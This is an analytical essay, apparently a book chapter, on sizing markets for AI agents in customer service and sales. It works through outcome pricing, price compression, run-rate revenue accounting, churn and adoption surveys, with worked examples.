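The department saves 3,600 hours, worth $108,000. This is the work of 1.8 people, but the department can only cut whole jobs, so it saves one salary of $60,000, or 10% of its pay. The other 1,600 hours are worth something only if the remaining employees have useful things to do with them. An estimate based on the 50% would be five times the pay saved. The software's price also has to come out of that saving.

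A market can also grow quickly by the same arithmetic. Suppose the AI improves until 95% of its work is acceptable, spot checks take 5% as long as the work, and setting up the small tasks becomes cheap enough to include them. The department then saves 7,200 hours, or 36% of its time, and can cut three jobs instead of one. Its savings in pay triple to $180,000, although the AI can do the same ten tasks as before.

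## Customer service: an estimate built and tested

Customer service is the easiest office function for testing a market estimate, because one large seller publishes a price for each request its AI resolves, and sellers have also reported volumes and revenue. American employers pay customer service representatives about $121 billion a year. If AI resolved 60% of the requests these representatives handle outside retail, at the best-known price, its sellers would earn about $10 billion a year in the United States. The sellers that publish revenue still earn much less than that, though some are growing very fast.

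### From pay to requests

The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 2,595,750 customer service representatives in May 2025 and puts their average pay at $46,590:

2,595,750 × $46,590 = $120.9 billion

This wage pool leaves out overtime and benefits, so employers spend more. It also includes some work that software can't take over. According to the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, 15% of these people work in retail, where some spend hours on their feet helping shoppers. Removing all retail jobs leaves about $103 billion. That cuts a little too much, since retailers answer calls and emails too.

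The world total is much less certain. Gartner (2022) estimated that there were about 17 million contact-centre agents worldwide. At American pay they would earn $792 billion a year, but many work in countries where pay is far lower. At an assumed average of $20,000 a year, they would earn $340 billion.

A bottom-up estimate needs the number of requests, or "contacts", that these people handle. This estimate assumes that each contact costs $6 in pay, which buys about 16 minutes of an average American representative's time, including gaps between calls. At that rate, a representative would handle about 7,800 contacts a year, or 32 per working day. That seems reasonable for a mix of phone calls and emails, but it is the weakest number in the calculation.

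### Charging for a resolved request

Intercom sells software for customer service teams. In 2026 it renamed itself Fin, after its AI agent, and Salesforce then bought it. Here, "Intercom" means the company and "Fin" means the agent. Poyar, who writes a newsletter on how software companies grow, reports that Intercom charges $0.99 for each request that Fin resolves without a person. HelpDesk, a competitor, reports the same price for 2026, plus at least $29 a month for each employee who uses the software.

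This is outcome pricing, so the seller earns nothing when the AI fails. "We're charging when we did the work properly," Intercom's co-founder Des Traynor said in Tech Disruptors' *Intercom Co-Founder on Outcome-Based AI Pricing Model* (2026). Intercom also offers a guarantee of up to $1 million if Fin misses its resolution targets, according to the GTMnow Podcast's *How Intercom Built the Highest-Performing AI Agent on the Market*.

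Chargebee, which sells billing software, describes how Intercom forecasts revenue from Fin. The forecast amounts to this formula:

revenue = conversations × share that Fin takes part in × share of those it resolves × price

The two shares are easy to confuse. Salesforce (2026) gives Fin's average resolution rate as 76%. If Fin takes part in 80% of a company's conversations and resolves 76% of those, it resolves 61% of the total. Salesforce's wording has also changed. When Salesforce (2026) announced the purchase in June, it mentioned "examples" of agents resolving 76% of support volume on average, which could describe a selection of good results.

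Outcome pricing makes the seller pay for failed attempts. Suppose each attempt costs 20 cents in computing. At a resolution rate of 25%, the seller makes four attempts for every request it can charge for, so computing takes 80 cents of the 99-cent price. At 76%, computing takes about 26 cents and the seller keeps 73. This gives the seller a strong reason to improve the product. Poyar reports that constant testing raised Fin's rate from about 25% at first to 56%.

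Buyer and seller still have to agree on what counts as a resolution, because customers leave a chat when they give up as well as when their problem is solved. Software sellers have traditionally reported "deflection", the share of customers who never reach an employee, which can include both groups. If a contract lets the seller charge for customers who gave up, the buyer pays for bad service. A buyer could check for this by counting how many customers return within a week with the same problem.

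### How price compression shrinks the pool

A hypothetical company receives one million contacts a year and pays its staff $6 for each. It buys an AI agent that resolves 60% of them for $0.99 each.

| | Before | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for contacts that people handle | $6,000,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Payment to the AI's seller | $0 | $594,000 |
| Total | $6,000,000 | $2,994,000 |

The AI does more than half of the work, but the seller's revenue is only about a tenth of the original wage pool because of price compression. Work that cost $3.6 million now costs $594,000. The seller's capture rate is $0.99 ÷ $6, or 16.5%, which is within the 10% to 30% that BCG assumed for Google Cloud and about twice Bank of America's rate.

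Fin's price seems to have fallen once already. The research firm Sacra says in *Intercom's $250M AI Support Bet* that Intercom first charged $1.90 per resolution. But the AI now resolves more of the contacts it receives, so the seller earns more from each million contacts.

| Stage | Share resolved | Price | Revenue per million contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 25% | $1.90 | $475,000 |
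| Later version | 56% | $0.99 | $554,000 |
| 2026 | 76% | $0.99 | $752,000 |

The price fell by almost half while revenue per million contacts rose by 58%. Revenue can't keep growing like this for long, because even an AI that resolved every contact would earn only $990,000 per million. If competitors then pushed the price down to 25 cents, revenue would fall to $250,000.

So far competition hasn't done this. Intercom has held its list price at $0.99 while Fin's resolution rate rose from 56% to 76%, although the cost of running a given model has fallen steeply. Large customers may get discounts, but there is some evidence that most pay close to the list price. SiliconANGLE's *Intercom’s customer service agent takes on new sales role* (2026) reports more than 2 million resolutions a week and run-rate revenue of more than $100 million in April:

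2 million × 52 × $0.99 = $103 million

The GTMnow Podcast gives the same revenue but only 1 million resolutions a week, which would bring in $51 million a year. That count is probably out of date, since Fin's company timeline lists it for 2024.

A price that has held for a few years is weak evidence about the long run. Many buyers now compare $0.99 with what they pay their staff, and at that price almost any American company saves money. Once most buyers have an AI agent, they will compare its price with the prices of other AI agents.

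### The estimate in full

The inputs can now be put together for the United States.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of customer service representatives | 2,595,750 × $46,590 | $120.9 billion |
| Pay outside retail | × 0.85 | $102.8 billion |
| Contacts a year | ÷ $6 | 17.1 billion |
| Contacts that AI resolves | × 0.60 | 10.3 billion |
| TAM | × $0.99 | $10.2 billion |
| Yearly revenue of all sellers | × 0.25 for adoption | $2.5 billion |

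Raising the resolution rate from 60% to 76% increases the TAM to $12.9 billion. The assumed $6 in pay per contact has a larger effect. If a contact costs $3 in pay, the same total wages cover twice as many contacts and the TAM doubles to $20.4 billion. If it costs $12, the TAM is $5.1 billion. The 25% adoption rate is also an assumption. In the survey that accompanied Bank of America's estimate, only 6% of organisations had agents in production in January 2025. At that rate, revenue would be about $600 million.

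Other methods give very different results for the same group of workers.

| Method | US customer service, per year |
|---|---|
| One software licence per representative, at $29 a month | $0.9 billion |
| Bank of America's percentages for 2030 | $1.0 billion |
| Bain's estimate for customer support | $6–12 billion |
| Contacts × resolution rate × price | $10.2 billion |
| BCG's percentages for customer service, at their highest | $26.5 billion |
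| All pay | $120.9 billion |

Bank of America's percentages describe expected sales in 2030, so the comparable figure is $2.5 billion rather than $10.2 billion. Bain's range is the most encouraging comparison because Bain reached it without using Fin's price.

The first row shows why sellers stopped sizing this market by software budgets. Intercom earns $348 a year from an American representative who uses its cheapest plan. If Fin resolved all 7,800 contacts that the representative handles in a year, Intercom would earn about $7,700, or 22 times as much. An analyst who counted only licences, as Damodaran counted only taxi fares, would have missed most of the market. The estimate in the last row, however, is too high by nearly as large a factor.

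American inputs can't simply be scaled up to the world. If 17 million agents each handled the same number of contacts as in the American estimate, and Fin resolved 60% of them at $0.99 each, the TAM would be about $79 billion. But a person paid $7,700 a year or less costs no more per contact than Fin. A call centre that pays its agents $5,000 would lose money by switching at the list price, so sellers would have to charge less there or accept a smaller market.

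### Gartner's prediction for 2026

In August 2022 Gartner predicted that conversational AI (chatbots and their spoken equivalents) would cut contact centres' labour costs by $80 billion in 2026. It expected AI to automate 10% of interactions by then, up from an estimated 1.6%. The forecast has a date and stated inputs, so it is easier to test than most market estimates.

If the saving came only from that tenth of interactions, the total labour bill would have to be $800 billion, or about $47,000 for each of the 17 million agents. That is almost exactly the average for an American representative in 2025, and it looks much too high as a world average.

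Gartner may also have counted partial automation. It said that an AI that collects a caller's name, policy number and reason for calling could save up to a third of the time an employee would otherwise spend. If the average agent costs $20,000, the world's labour bill is $340 billion, and automating a tenth of the work saves $34 billion. To save the other $46 billion, companies would need to get the full one-third saving on about 45% of the remaining interactions. That is possible, but it is a far bolder forecast than automating one interaction in ten.

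The evidence on what happened in 2026 is indirect. At 7,800 contacts per agent, one in ten of the world's contacts would be about 13 billion a year. In April, Fin was resolving contacts at a rate of about 104 million a year. If all the reported run-rate revenue from Sierra and Salesforce's Agentforce also came from resolutions priced at $0.99, that would add about 1.6 billion a year. The three products together would then account for about 1.3% of all contacts. The rest of the 13 billion would have to come from older chatbots, smaller sellers and systems that companies built for themselves. These may well handle many contacts, but public revenue figures don't show it.

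American employment figures are also hard to interpret. FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 2.10 million full-time customer service representatives in 2022 and 1.93 million in 2025. This 8% fall is close to the extra 8.4% of interactions that Gartner expected AI to automate, but nearly all of it came between 2023 and 2024, when AI agents that could resolve requests were new. Employment barely changed the following year. It was also lower in 2021 than in 2025, at 1.86 million.

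The official survey of employers shows a more recent fall. *Customer Service Representatives salary*, an unofficial copy of the government's data, lists 2,725,930 representatives in May 2024, and the number fell by about 130,000, or 4.8%, over the next year. Because average pay rose, the wage pool shrank by only $2.8 billion. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that these jobs will fall by 141,800 between 2025 and 2035, partly because of automation. The one-year fall was nearly as large, though the survey pools three years of responses and isn't designed for precise yearly comparisons.

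Even if AI caused the whole 8% fall in full-time jobs, and the same fall occurred everywhere, the saving would be $64 billion on Gartner's implied labour bill and $27 billion at $20,000 per agent. The $80 billion prediction therefore looks too high, probably more because of the pay it assumed than the amount of automation. The fall in jobs could understate the saving if the number of customer contacts has grown, since companies may also have avoided new hiring.

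Gartner was also wrong about how the technology would spread, and here it was too cautious. Three months before ChatGPT's release, it predicted that large projects would take years, cost $1,000 to $1,500 per agent to integrate, and appeal at first mainly to organisations with at least 2,500 agents. By April 2026, Fin had more than 8,000 customers, with an average of about 250 resolutions a week each. At $0.99 per resolution, that costs a customer about $13,000 a year.

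### What the sellers earn

| Product or company | Run-rate revenue | Date | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin | more than $100 million | April 2026 | The AI agent |
| Intercom | $400 million | April 2026 | The whole company |
| Sierra | more than $400 million | November 2026 | Agents for service and other work |
| Agentforce | $1.2 billion | Quarter to April 2026 | Agents for several departments |

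These run rates cover customers worldwide. Fin and Sierra together come to about $500 million, or 5% of the $10.2 billion TAM for the United States alone. Adding all of Agentforce would raise that share to about a sixth, but much of Agentforce's revenue may come from outside customer service.

Growth has been fast. Sierra's *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026) says the company reached its $400 million in just over two and a half years. Salesforce reported that Agentforce had grown by 205% in a year. SiliconANGLE repeats Intercom's figure of 350% a year for Fin, which is harder to reconcile with Fin's weekly resolutions, which roughly doubled between 2024 and April 2026. At a fixed price per resolution, revenue can grow only as fast as resolutions. Perhaps many of the early resolutions were free or heavily discounted.

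Counts of "tasks" are less useful than revenue. Salesforce's AI agents and features handled 7.2 billion tasks in one quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). At that pace they would handle 29 billion a year, more than all the contacts in the American estimate. The roughly $3.9 billion of run-rate revenue from Agentforce and Salesforce's data product works out to less than 14 cents per task, so most of these tasks must be much smaller than a resolved request.

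Investors value similar companies very differently. Sierra is raising money at a $30 billion valuation, almost double its value in May (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sierra raises $1.75B at a $30B valuation for AI customer service agents*). The new valuation is about 75 times Sierra's run-rate revenue. Salesforce agreed to pay about $3.6 billion for Intercom, or nine times Intercom's run-rate revenue. Most of Intercom's revenue came from older, slower-growing software, which explains some of the difference.

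Decagon, another start-up, whose customers include Delta Air Lines and Ticketmaster, was worth $4.5 billion earlier in 2026. In October, Business Insider reported that Decagon was looking for a buyer and had held early talks with the software company ServiceNow (cited in 何, *AI Agent 新創 Decagon 傳洽談出售，ServiceNow 考慮出手*, 2026). ServiceNow denied any interest (PYMNTS, *ServiceNow Denies Reports of Takeover Interest in AI Agent Startup Decagon*, 2026). Large firms have been paying high prices for AI start-ups, so a company looking for a buyer isn't necessarily struggling. Without a revenue figure, Decagon provides little evidence about the size of the market.

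### What the buyers have done

The American insurer Guardian Life will use Sierra's agents for about 1 million calls a year about dental benefits, according to *Guardian hands 1 million dental calls a year to Sierra's AI agents* (Dina, 2026). That is the same number of calls as the invented company above. At $6 a call, staff would cost Guardian $6 million a year to handle them. Sierra doesn't publish its prices, but at Fin's price it would earn less than $1 million a year from the contract, even if its agents resolved every call.

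Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known buyer. It announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human agent, though the assistant continued to handle a large share of the chats.

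Klarna's figures also cast doubt on the assumed $6. At its first month's pace, the assistant would hold 27.6 million conversations a year, so the $40 million comes to about $1.45 per conversation. Klarna's staff apparently handled short chats quickly and cheaply. An outside seller charging $0.99 per resolution would have taken roughly two-thirds of what the software was worth to Klarna. A company with work like this has good reason to build its own system or negotiate a lower price, so the $0.99 price may last longer for long phone calls than for short chats.

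Salesforce has cut its own support staff much further. In September 2025 Benioff said its AI agents had helped it go from 9,000 support staff to about 5,000, and the company moved some of the others to different jobs. Salesforce sells these agents and so has a reason to praise them, but a cut of about 44% is hard to explain without a real saving.

That cut is smaller than the resolution rates sellers advertise, as one would expect if AI takes the easy requests. Suppose the 600,000 contacts that AI resolves in the example would have cost $4 each in pay, while the other 400,000 cost $9 each. Total pay without AI would still be $6 million, but the company now saves $2.4 million instead of $3.6 million. The seller's revenue is the same, so its capture rate rises from 16.5% to about 25%, and it has less room to raise prices than the average cost of a contact suggests.

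Companies can use saved time to cut payroll more easily in customer service than in most office work, because contact centres are often large and people leave these jobs quickly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 289,500 openings a year, equal to 11% of customer service jobs, all to replace people who move to other occupations or stop working. An employer with typical turnover could therefore shrink its team by about a tenth each year without dismissing anyone.

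Service software also earns less from licences when support teams shrink. Sacra's *Outcome-Based Pricing Shrinks Support Teams* says Intercom's growth slowed to 10% in 2023 as its customers' teams shrank and added fewer users. Charging for resolutions let Intercom earn money from the shift to smaller teams, which was hurting its older licence business.

### More requests and other kinds of work

Sellers have two replies to price compression. The simpler one is that demand for service will grow as it gets cheaper. Customers now give up after waiting on hold, and companies hide their phone numbers because every call costs money. A company that pays $0.99 instead of $6 might answer at any hour and in any language, and encourage questions it used to discourage.

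Some growth of this kind seems likely, but the elasticity would have to be very high to restore the original pool. For the seller in the example to collect $6 million, its AI would have to resolve about 6 million requests a year instead of 600,000. Most people contact an insurer or a phone company because something has gone wrong or they don't understand a bill. They won't do that ten times as often because the answer comes faster, and a well-run company will try to prevent these problems. Software that contacts companies on behalf of consumers could change this, since it could ask every insurer for a quote each month. Fin's growth isn't evidence either way, because its published totals don't separate new requests from those that employees used to answer.

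The stronger reply is that sellers can move into other work. Sierra charges for resolved problems, but also for "a loan originated, a driver onboarded, an insurance claim paid, a subscriber saved". Some of these outcomes are worth far more than the pay the AI replaces. If a saved subscriber pays $20 a month for another year, the company gains $240. A seller that took a tenth of that would earn $24, about 24 times Fin's price for a resolution.

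Intercom moved into sales work in April 2026. The software company Attio, one of the first to use Fin for sales, reported more than 1,600 conversations that produced over 50 promising leads. This is a small, early result that Intercom chose to publish, and it doesn't show how many leads bought anything.

Official pay figures give a rough idea of how much two of Sierra's examples could add to the TAM. American loan interviewers and clerks earn about $8.7 billion a year in total, insurance claims and policy clerks $11.3 billion, and claims adjusters and investigators $26.1 billion. Adding this $46 billion would enlarge the customer service pool by 38%. With the same 60% share and 16.5% capture rate, the TAM would grow by about $4.6 billion. Those rates are probably too high for adjusters, who have to judge what a claim is worth.

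Sierra's valuation seems to depend on this expansion or on sales abroad. Salesforce paid nine times revenue for Intercom. At that multiple, a company worth $30 billion would need about $3.3 billion of revenue a year, which is a third of the American TAM for customer service, or a little under a quarter of the TAM including loans and claims. Sierra's announcement doesn't split its $400 million between resolved problems and the more valuable outcomes, so it isn't yet clear how much of the expansion has happened.

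## AI sales agents: how early revenue can mislead

A start-up's early revenue can overstate the market for its product, because some of the customers who have agreed to pay may only be trying it. 11x, a British start-up founded in 2022, sells AI agents that do the work of sales development representatives, the employees who find prospective customers, write to them and book meetings for more senior salespeople. Its run-rate revenue reportedly passed $10 million within two years of launch. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported that most of 11x's early customers had used exit clauses to end their contracts.

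11x had raised more than $70 million, mainly from the venture firms Benchmark and Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). When a16z led the second large round, its *Investing in 11x* said that the agents "actually work" and that people replied to one of them, Alice, three times as often as to human representatives. But customers will keep paying only if enough of those replies lead to orders.

*AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, OnlyCFO's commentary for finance staff at software companies, goes through TechCrunch's allegations. 11x had displayed the logos of companies that weren't its customers, including the data company ZoomInfo, which said it had never given permission. Instead of offering trials, 11x had sold one-year contracts that customers could leave after three months. It counted the full year's value as recurring revenue, didn't separate these contracts from firm ones, and kept some in the total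 after the customer had left. It had also billed some customers twice for the first three months. One person told TechCrunch that 11x was losing 70–80% of the customers "that came through the door".

11x called the churn figure misleading. It said that many of its first customers had left but that its retention rate was now 79%. Its founder and chief executive, Hasan Sukkar, admitted that the company had been careless about logos. In response to a claim that 11x was in financial trouble, he said it had nearly $70 million in cash. Andreessen Horowitz denied considering legal action, and partners at both venture firms publicly defended the company. OnlyCFO thought poor record-keeping was a more likely explanation than deliberate deception.

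Both churn figures could be right. A product that was bad in 2023 may have been much better by 2025, and the remaining customers were the ones it suited. Retention also depends on when a company measures it. If customers can leave only after three months or at the end of the year, retention among those in their sixth month will look excellent.

Sukkar stepped down in May 2025, and the chief technology officer, Prabhav Jain, replaced him, according to Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025). By March 2026, 11x was telling customers that its agents wouldn't replace their sales teams, a smaller claim than its early talk of "digital workers" suggested. Sultan (2026), in *Ramp Ranks 11x #1 in Enterprise Adoption for AI-First GTM*, an article for 11x's own site, reports that 40% of large companies buying this kind of software chose 11x. The figure comes from Ramp's purchasing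 data and suggests that 11x recovered from the affair. But it is a share of existing buyers, so it doesn't show how many companies want an AI sales agent.

### Four ways a run rate can overstate sales

Accounting rules don't define run-rate revenue, and a company can calculate it by scaling up as little as one day's revenue to a full year, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. OpenAI wouldn't tell Forlini how it calculates its figure. Landymore (2026) says in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company combines the money from active subscriptions with a projection of a year's usage. Two companies with the same sales can therefore honestly announce different run rates.

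Suppose 100 companies sign one-year contracts for $60,000 each, and each may leave after a three-month pilot. The seller can announce an annual run rate of $6 million on the day they sign. If 75 of them leave after the pilot, having paid $15,000 each, the seller collects about $2.6 million in the first year and begins the second with a run rate of $1.5 million.

OnlyCFO does not object to exit clauses, which are common when a start-up sells something new, as long as investors know how much revenue depends on them. It would call this revenue "experimental" run-rate revenue. It also asks how such a contract differs from charging by usage, where the customer can stop at any time and most companies still report a run rate. One practical difference is that a customer who stops using a usage-priced product drops out of the next month's sales automatically, while a cancelled contract stays in the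 total until somebody removes it.

**Contracted but unused spending.** A customer might commit to 100,000 resolved requests a year at $1 each but use only 30,000. If the customer pays by usage, the seller earns $30,000 on a contract it may have announced as $100,000. If the customer pays in advance, the seller keeps the $100,000 but will probably get a much smaller renewal.

Sellers know about this problem, because they have changed how they pay their staff. SaaStr, a site for software founders, reports a January 2026 survey of more than 150 sales and marketing executives by the investment firm ICONIQ. In 63% of deals worth at least $100,000 a year, the seller could take back the salesperson's commission if the customer didn't use what it had agreed to buy. This usually happened three to six months after signing. A run rate announced before then includes sales for which the seller could still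 take back the commission.

A run rate based on one strong period can overstate annual revenue. OpenAI's advertising business had a run rate of $2 billion before the 2026 holiday season and $3 billion after the Cyber Monday sales, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). If the higher figure came from a single day, the extra $1 billion represents less than $3 million of actual revenue. Advertisers spend heavily on that day every year and then cut back. Office software sales are seasonal too. A tax product sells best before the filing deadline, and many companies spend what is left of their budgets in December.

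Growth rates can mislead in the same way. OpenAI's total run rate rose by more than 20% in July 2026, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push*. At 20% a month, $40 billion would become $69 billion in three months and $357 billion in a year. The actual run rate was about $50 billion at the end of September and about the same at the end of November.

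**Gross and net counting.** Much of AI companies' revenue comes through partners, such as cloud providers that resell their models. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gives the example of a customer who pays a cloud provider $100. Anthropic counts the whole $100 as revenue and the provider's cut as an expense, which is gross counting. OpenAI counts only its own share of certain partner sales, which is net counting. If the provider keeps $20, the sale adds $100 to Anthropic's revenue but would add $80 to OpenAI's under net counting.

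In September 2026 news outlets reported that OpenAI had a run rate of $70 billion. In October the September figure turned out to be about $50 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated* attributes the lower figure to what OpenAI had told investors. The higher figure came from an adjustment for investors who wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic. Someone had "grossed up" OpenAI's revenue to match Anthropic's accounting method, and the result circulated without that explanation.

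Both methods follow accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the AI company is the principal in the sale or only an agent. A principal controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), says that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions.

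The size of the effect varies a lot between companies. Net counting would cut Anthropic's revenue by only 6–10%, according to a person familiar with its finances, whereas gross counting raised OpenAI's by 40%. An increase that large is possible if a partner sells a lot of OpenAI's technology and passes on only a small part of the price. For example, if a partner sold $25 billion of OpenAI's technology and passed on a fifth of that, OpenAI would count $5 billion as revenue under net counting and $25 billion under gross counting.

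The gross figure is often better for testing a market estimate because it measures what customers pay, as Uber's gross bookings did. But it already includes the partner's revenue from the same sales, so adding that revenue would count it twice. The risk of double counting is even greater with companies that build on another company's model. If an employer pays a start-up $100 for finished bookkeeping and the start-up pays OpenAI $30 of it, their revenues add up to $130, though the customer spent only $100.

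OpenAI's total also includes a lot of revenue unrelated to office work, such as advertising and household subscriptions. Its run rate from business customers is more relevant to an estimate for office automation than the $50 billion. OpenAI says that rate doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but Forlini's article gives no dollar amount.

### What 70% churn does to $10 million

Suppose a start-up has $10 million of run-rate revenue from customers it signed this year, and each customer spends the same amount until it leaves. At 70% yearly churn, the low end of the range reported for 11x, $3 million remains after one year. The table compares this with the 21% churn that 11x's reply implies.

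| Time since signing | Left with 70% churn a year | Left with 21% churn a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 1 year | $3.0 million | $7.9 million |
| 2 years | $0.9 million | $6.2 million |
| 3 years | $0.3 million | $4.9 million |

Growth can hide high churn for some time. To double its run rate to $20 million in the next year, the start-up with 70% churn must sign $17 million of new business, and the one with 21% churn must sign $12.1 million. Both can then announce that their run rate has doubled, but the first has used up 40% more prospects, and most of its new customers will also leave.

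Eventually new sales only replace the customers who have left:

highest run rate = new sales per year ÷ yearly churn

If the start-up signs $10 million of new business every year, its run rate levels off at about $14 million if churn is 70% and about $48 million if churn is 21%. High churn can therefore keep a company from ever becoming large, even if it sells well and people want to try its product.

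Churn also matters for the market estimate, because a TAM assumes that every customer keeps paying. If 10,000 companies each try a $60,000-a-year product and 70% of them permanently cancel after a year, the market is $600 million in the first year and at most $180 million a year after that.

But high early churn doesn't prove that a market is small. Customers who left an AI product in 2024 were rejecting what models could do then, and some may come back. If the later retention figure is right, an investor in 11x who had assumed that 70–80% of customers would always leave would have been too pessimistic. The most useful evidence would be the share of spending that remains after 13 months, when the one-year contracts have come up for renewal. Showing it separately for the customers who signed in each quarter would reveal whether newer customers stay longer than older ones did.

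### Why early buyers are a poor sample

The first companies to buy an AI agent are unusually keen on AI. They put up with the agent's faults, rewrite its instructions and assign good people to make it work. In Scale Venture Partners' *State of GTM AI* (2025), marketing teams that used AI for jobs such as analysing campaigns were three to five times as likely to increase the number of prospects they found and won as other teams that used AI. AI probably explains some of the difference. But a team that reorganises its work around a new tool is likely to be well run already, and might have improved without the tool. Scale also invests in software companies, so it has an interest in the result.

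Early buyers often pay from a budget set aside for experiments. They don't have to show a saving at first, and a $60,000 trial needs little approval in a large company. When the experiment ends, the buyer has to weigh the product against salaries and other software, and looks at it more critically. The figures in Ramp's *AI-native software is quickly climbing the ranks* (2026) fit this pattern. Among products that help salespeople do their work, the share of businesses using the newer AI tools rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points in a year, while the established products lost 0.3 points. Spending shifted less than customers did. Buyers may have been running small trials alongside their old software, or the newer tools may have been cheaper.

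Companies also begin with the work that suits AI best. An agent can write thousands of similar sales emails, and a bad one does little harm because the recipient deletes it. Mistakes in payroll or tax do much more. Similarly, UiPath drew the wrong conclusion from its heaviest users because they had more repetitive work than other companies of the same size.

Sales agents may also become less useful to each company as more companies use them. A purchasing manager may answer a well-researched email from one supplier, but if fifty suppliers use the same kind of agent, she will probably ignore all their emails or install a better spam filter. 11x warns on its own blog that when a customer sends more messages, reply rates fall and more messages fail to arrive. It also says spam is the most common worry among prospective buyers. Alice's threefold advantage in replies was measured when few companies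 had such an agent, so it's a poor basis for estimating what every sales department would pay.

### Two markets that look the same for three years

Forecasters usually expect the number of customers to follow an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and levels off when most companies that want the product have it. The early part of the curve contains very little information about where it will level off.

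Suppose two products start with 100 customers each. In the first market 10,000 companies will eventually want the product, and in the second 100,000 will. The number of customers after *t* years follows the same formula in both, where *K* is the number who will eventually buy:

customers = K ÷ (1 + (K/100 − 1) ÷ 2ᵗ)

When few companies have bought, this is almost the same as doubling every year. Growth slows as the remaining buyers run out.

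| Year | Market of 10,000 | Market of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 198 | 200 |
| 2 | 388 | 399 |
| 3 | 748 | 794 |
| 6 | 3,926 | 6,021 |
| 10 | 9,118 | 50,618 |

After three years the two products' customer numbers differ by only 6%, a gap that one good quarter or a change in how the seller counts customers could easily explain. After ten years, one product has more than five times as many customers as the other. An investor looking at the first four rows could fit either curve and get a market of almost any size, depending on the ceiling she assumed.

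OpenAI's revenue provides a real-world test of this kind of extrapolation. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *OpenAI's revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025) fitted a curve to OpenAI's run rate, which had risen from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. The curve showed the run rate growing 3.2 times a year and passing $20 billion by the end of 2025. It had reached $21.4 billion by then, according to Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026).

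Continuing from there at the same rate gives about $62 billion for the end of November 2026. The actual figure was $50 billion, a fifth lower. Forlini reports that OpenAI also fell about 20% short of its internal target, so the company had expected about as much as the curve implies. This is a small error for a forecast, and revenue still more than doubled in eleven months. But almost all of the growth came before October, so the curve's error will be much larger by the spring if revenue stays flat.

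Two months of flat revenue are too few to tell whether OpenAI is near a ceiling. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that Forlini and Landymore summarise, the cause was the poor reception of GPT-6.2, which a better model could fix. Falling prices may also have contributed. Benzinga cites an index in which the price of leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July. A seller whose prices fall by a quarter needs a third more usage to keep its revenue level, so usage may still be growing quickly. Extrapolation can also produce estimates that are too low, as cautious forecasts for Anthropic were.

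### What ordinary companies report

Broader surveys help correct for the keenness of early buyers if their samples don't share that bias. ICONIQ found that in 71% of the sales development teams it asked about, most employees used AI regularly. Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) says more than half of American businesses now pay for AI, but its data come from Ramp's own customers, who chose a fairly new financial technology company to handle their spending and are probably quicker than most to try other software.

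A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). This share is about half of Ramp's and comes from a survey of businesses of all kinds. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%, so a founder who assumed that software companies were typical would overestimate the number of customers by a factor of more than two. The Census share is also biased, because it gives a three-person shop the same weight as a bank. If large firms adopt sooner, the companies using AI employ more than a quarter of the workforce.

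Many companies also use AI without making money from it. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, only 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on operating profit, and that share had not been rising.

But when a company spends little on AI, even a large return barely changes its profit. Suppose a company with a yearly profit of $100 million spends $200,000 on AI and saves $600,000. It has tripled its money, but its profit has risen by only 0.4%, too little to stand out from the usual changes in sales and costs. McKinsey's result is therefore good evidence that AI hasn't yet transformed most companies' finances, but weak evidence about whether the average purchase pays for itself, which determines whether a customer renews.

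MIT's Project NANDA, which researches technology for connecting AI agents, was much more pessimistic. Its report *The GenAI Divide* (2025) claimed that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. The researchers had interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior staff at conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly described projects.

The 95% figure uses a narrow definition of success and, oddly, consists mostly of organisations that had never run a pilot. It refers to AI tools built for a particular company or task. About 60% of organisations had considered one, 20% had run a pilot, and 5% had put one into use with a marked and lasting effect, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. General tools such as ChatGPT did better, with about 40% of organisations deploying them. The researchers also looked for results within about six months, which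 is early for a project that changes how a department works. People at conferences who agree to discuss their AI projects aren't a random sample, so even the 5% is only a rough guess.

Still, a failure rate of three in four among pilots would be a serious problem for anyone who counts pilots as recurring revenue. The rate is close to the churn reported for 11x, although it measures failed projects rather than lost customers. Both figures describe products from before the large improvements in models during 2026, so neither is a reliable forecast for products sold now.

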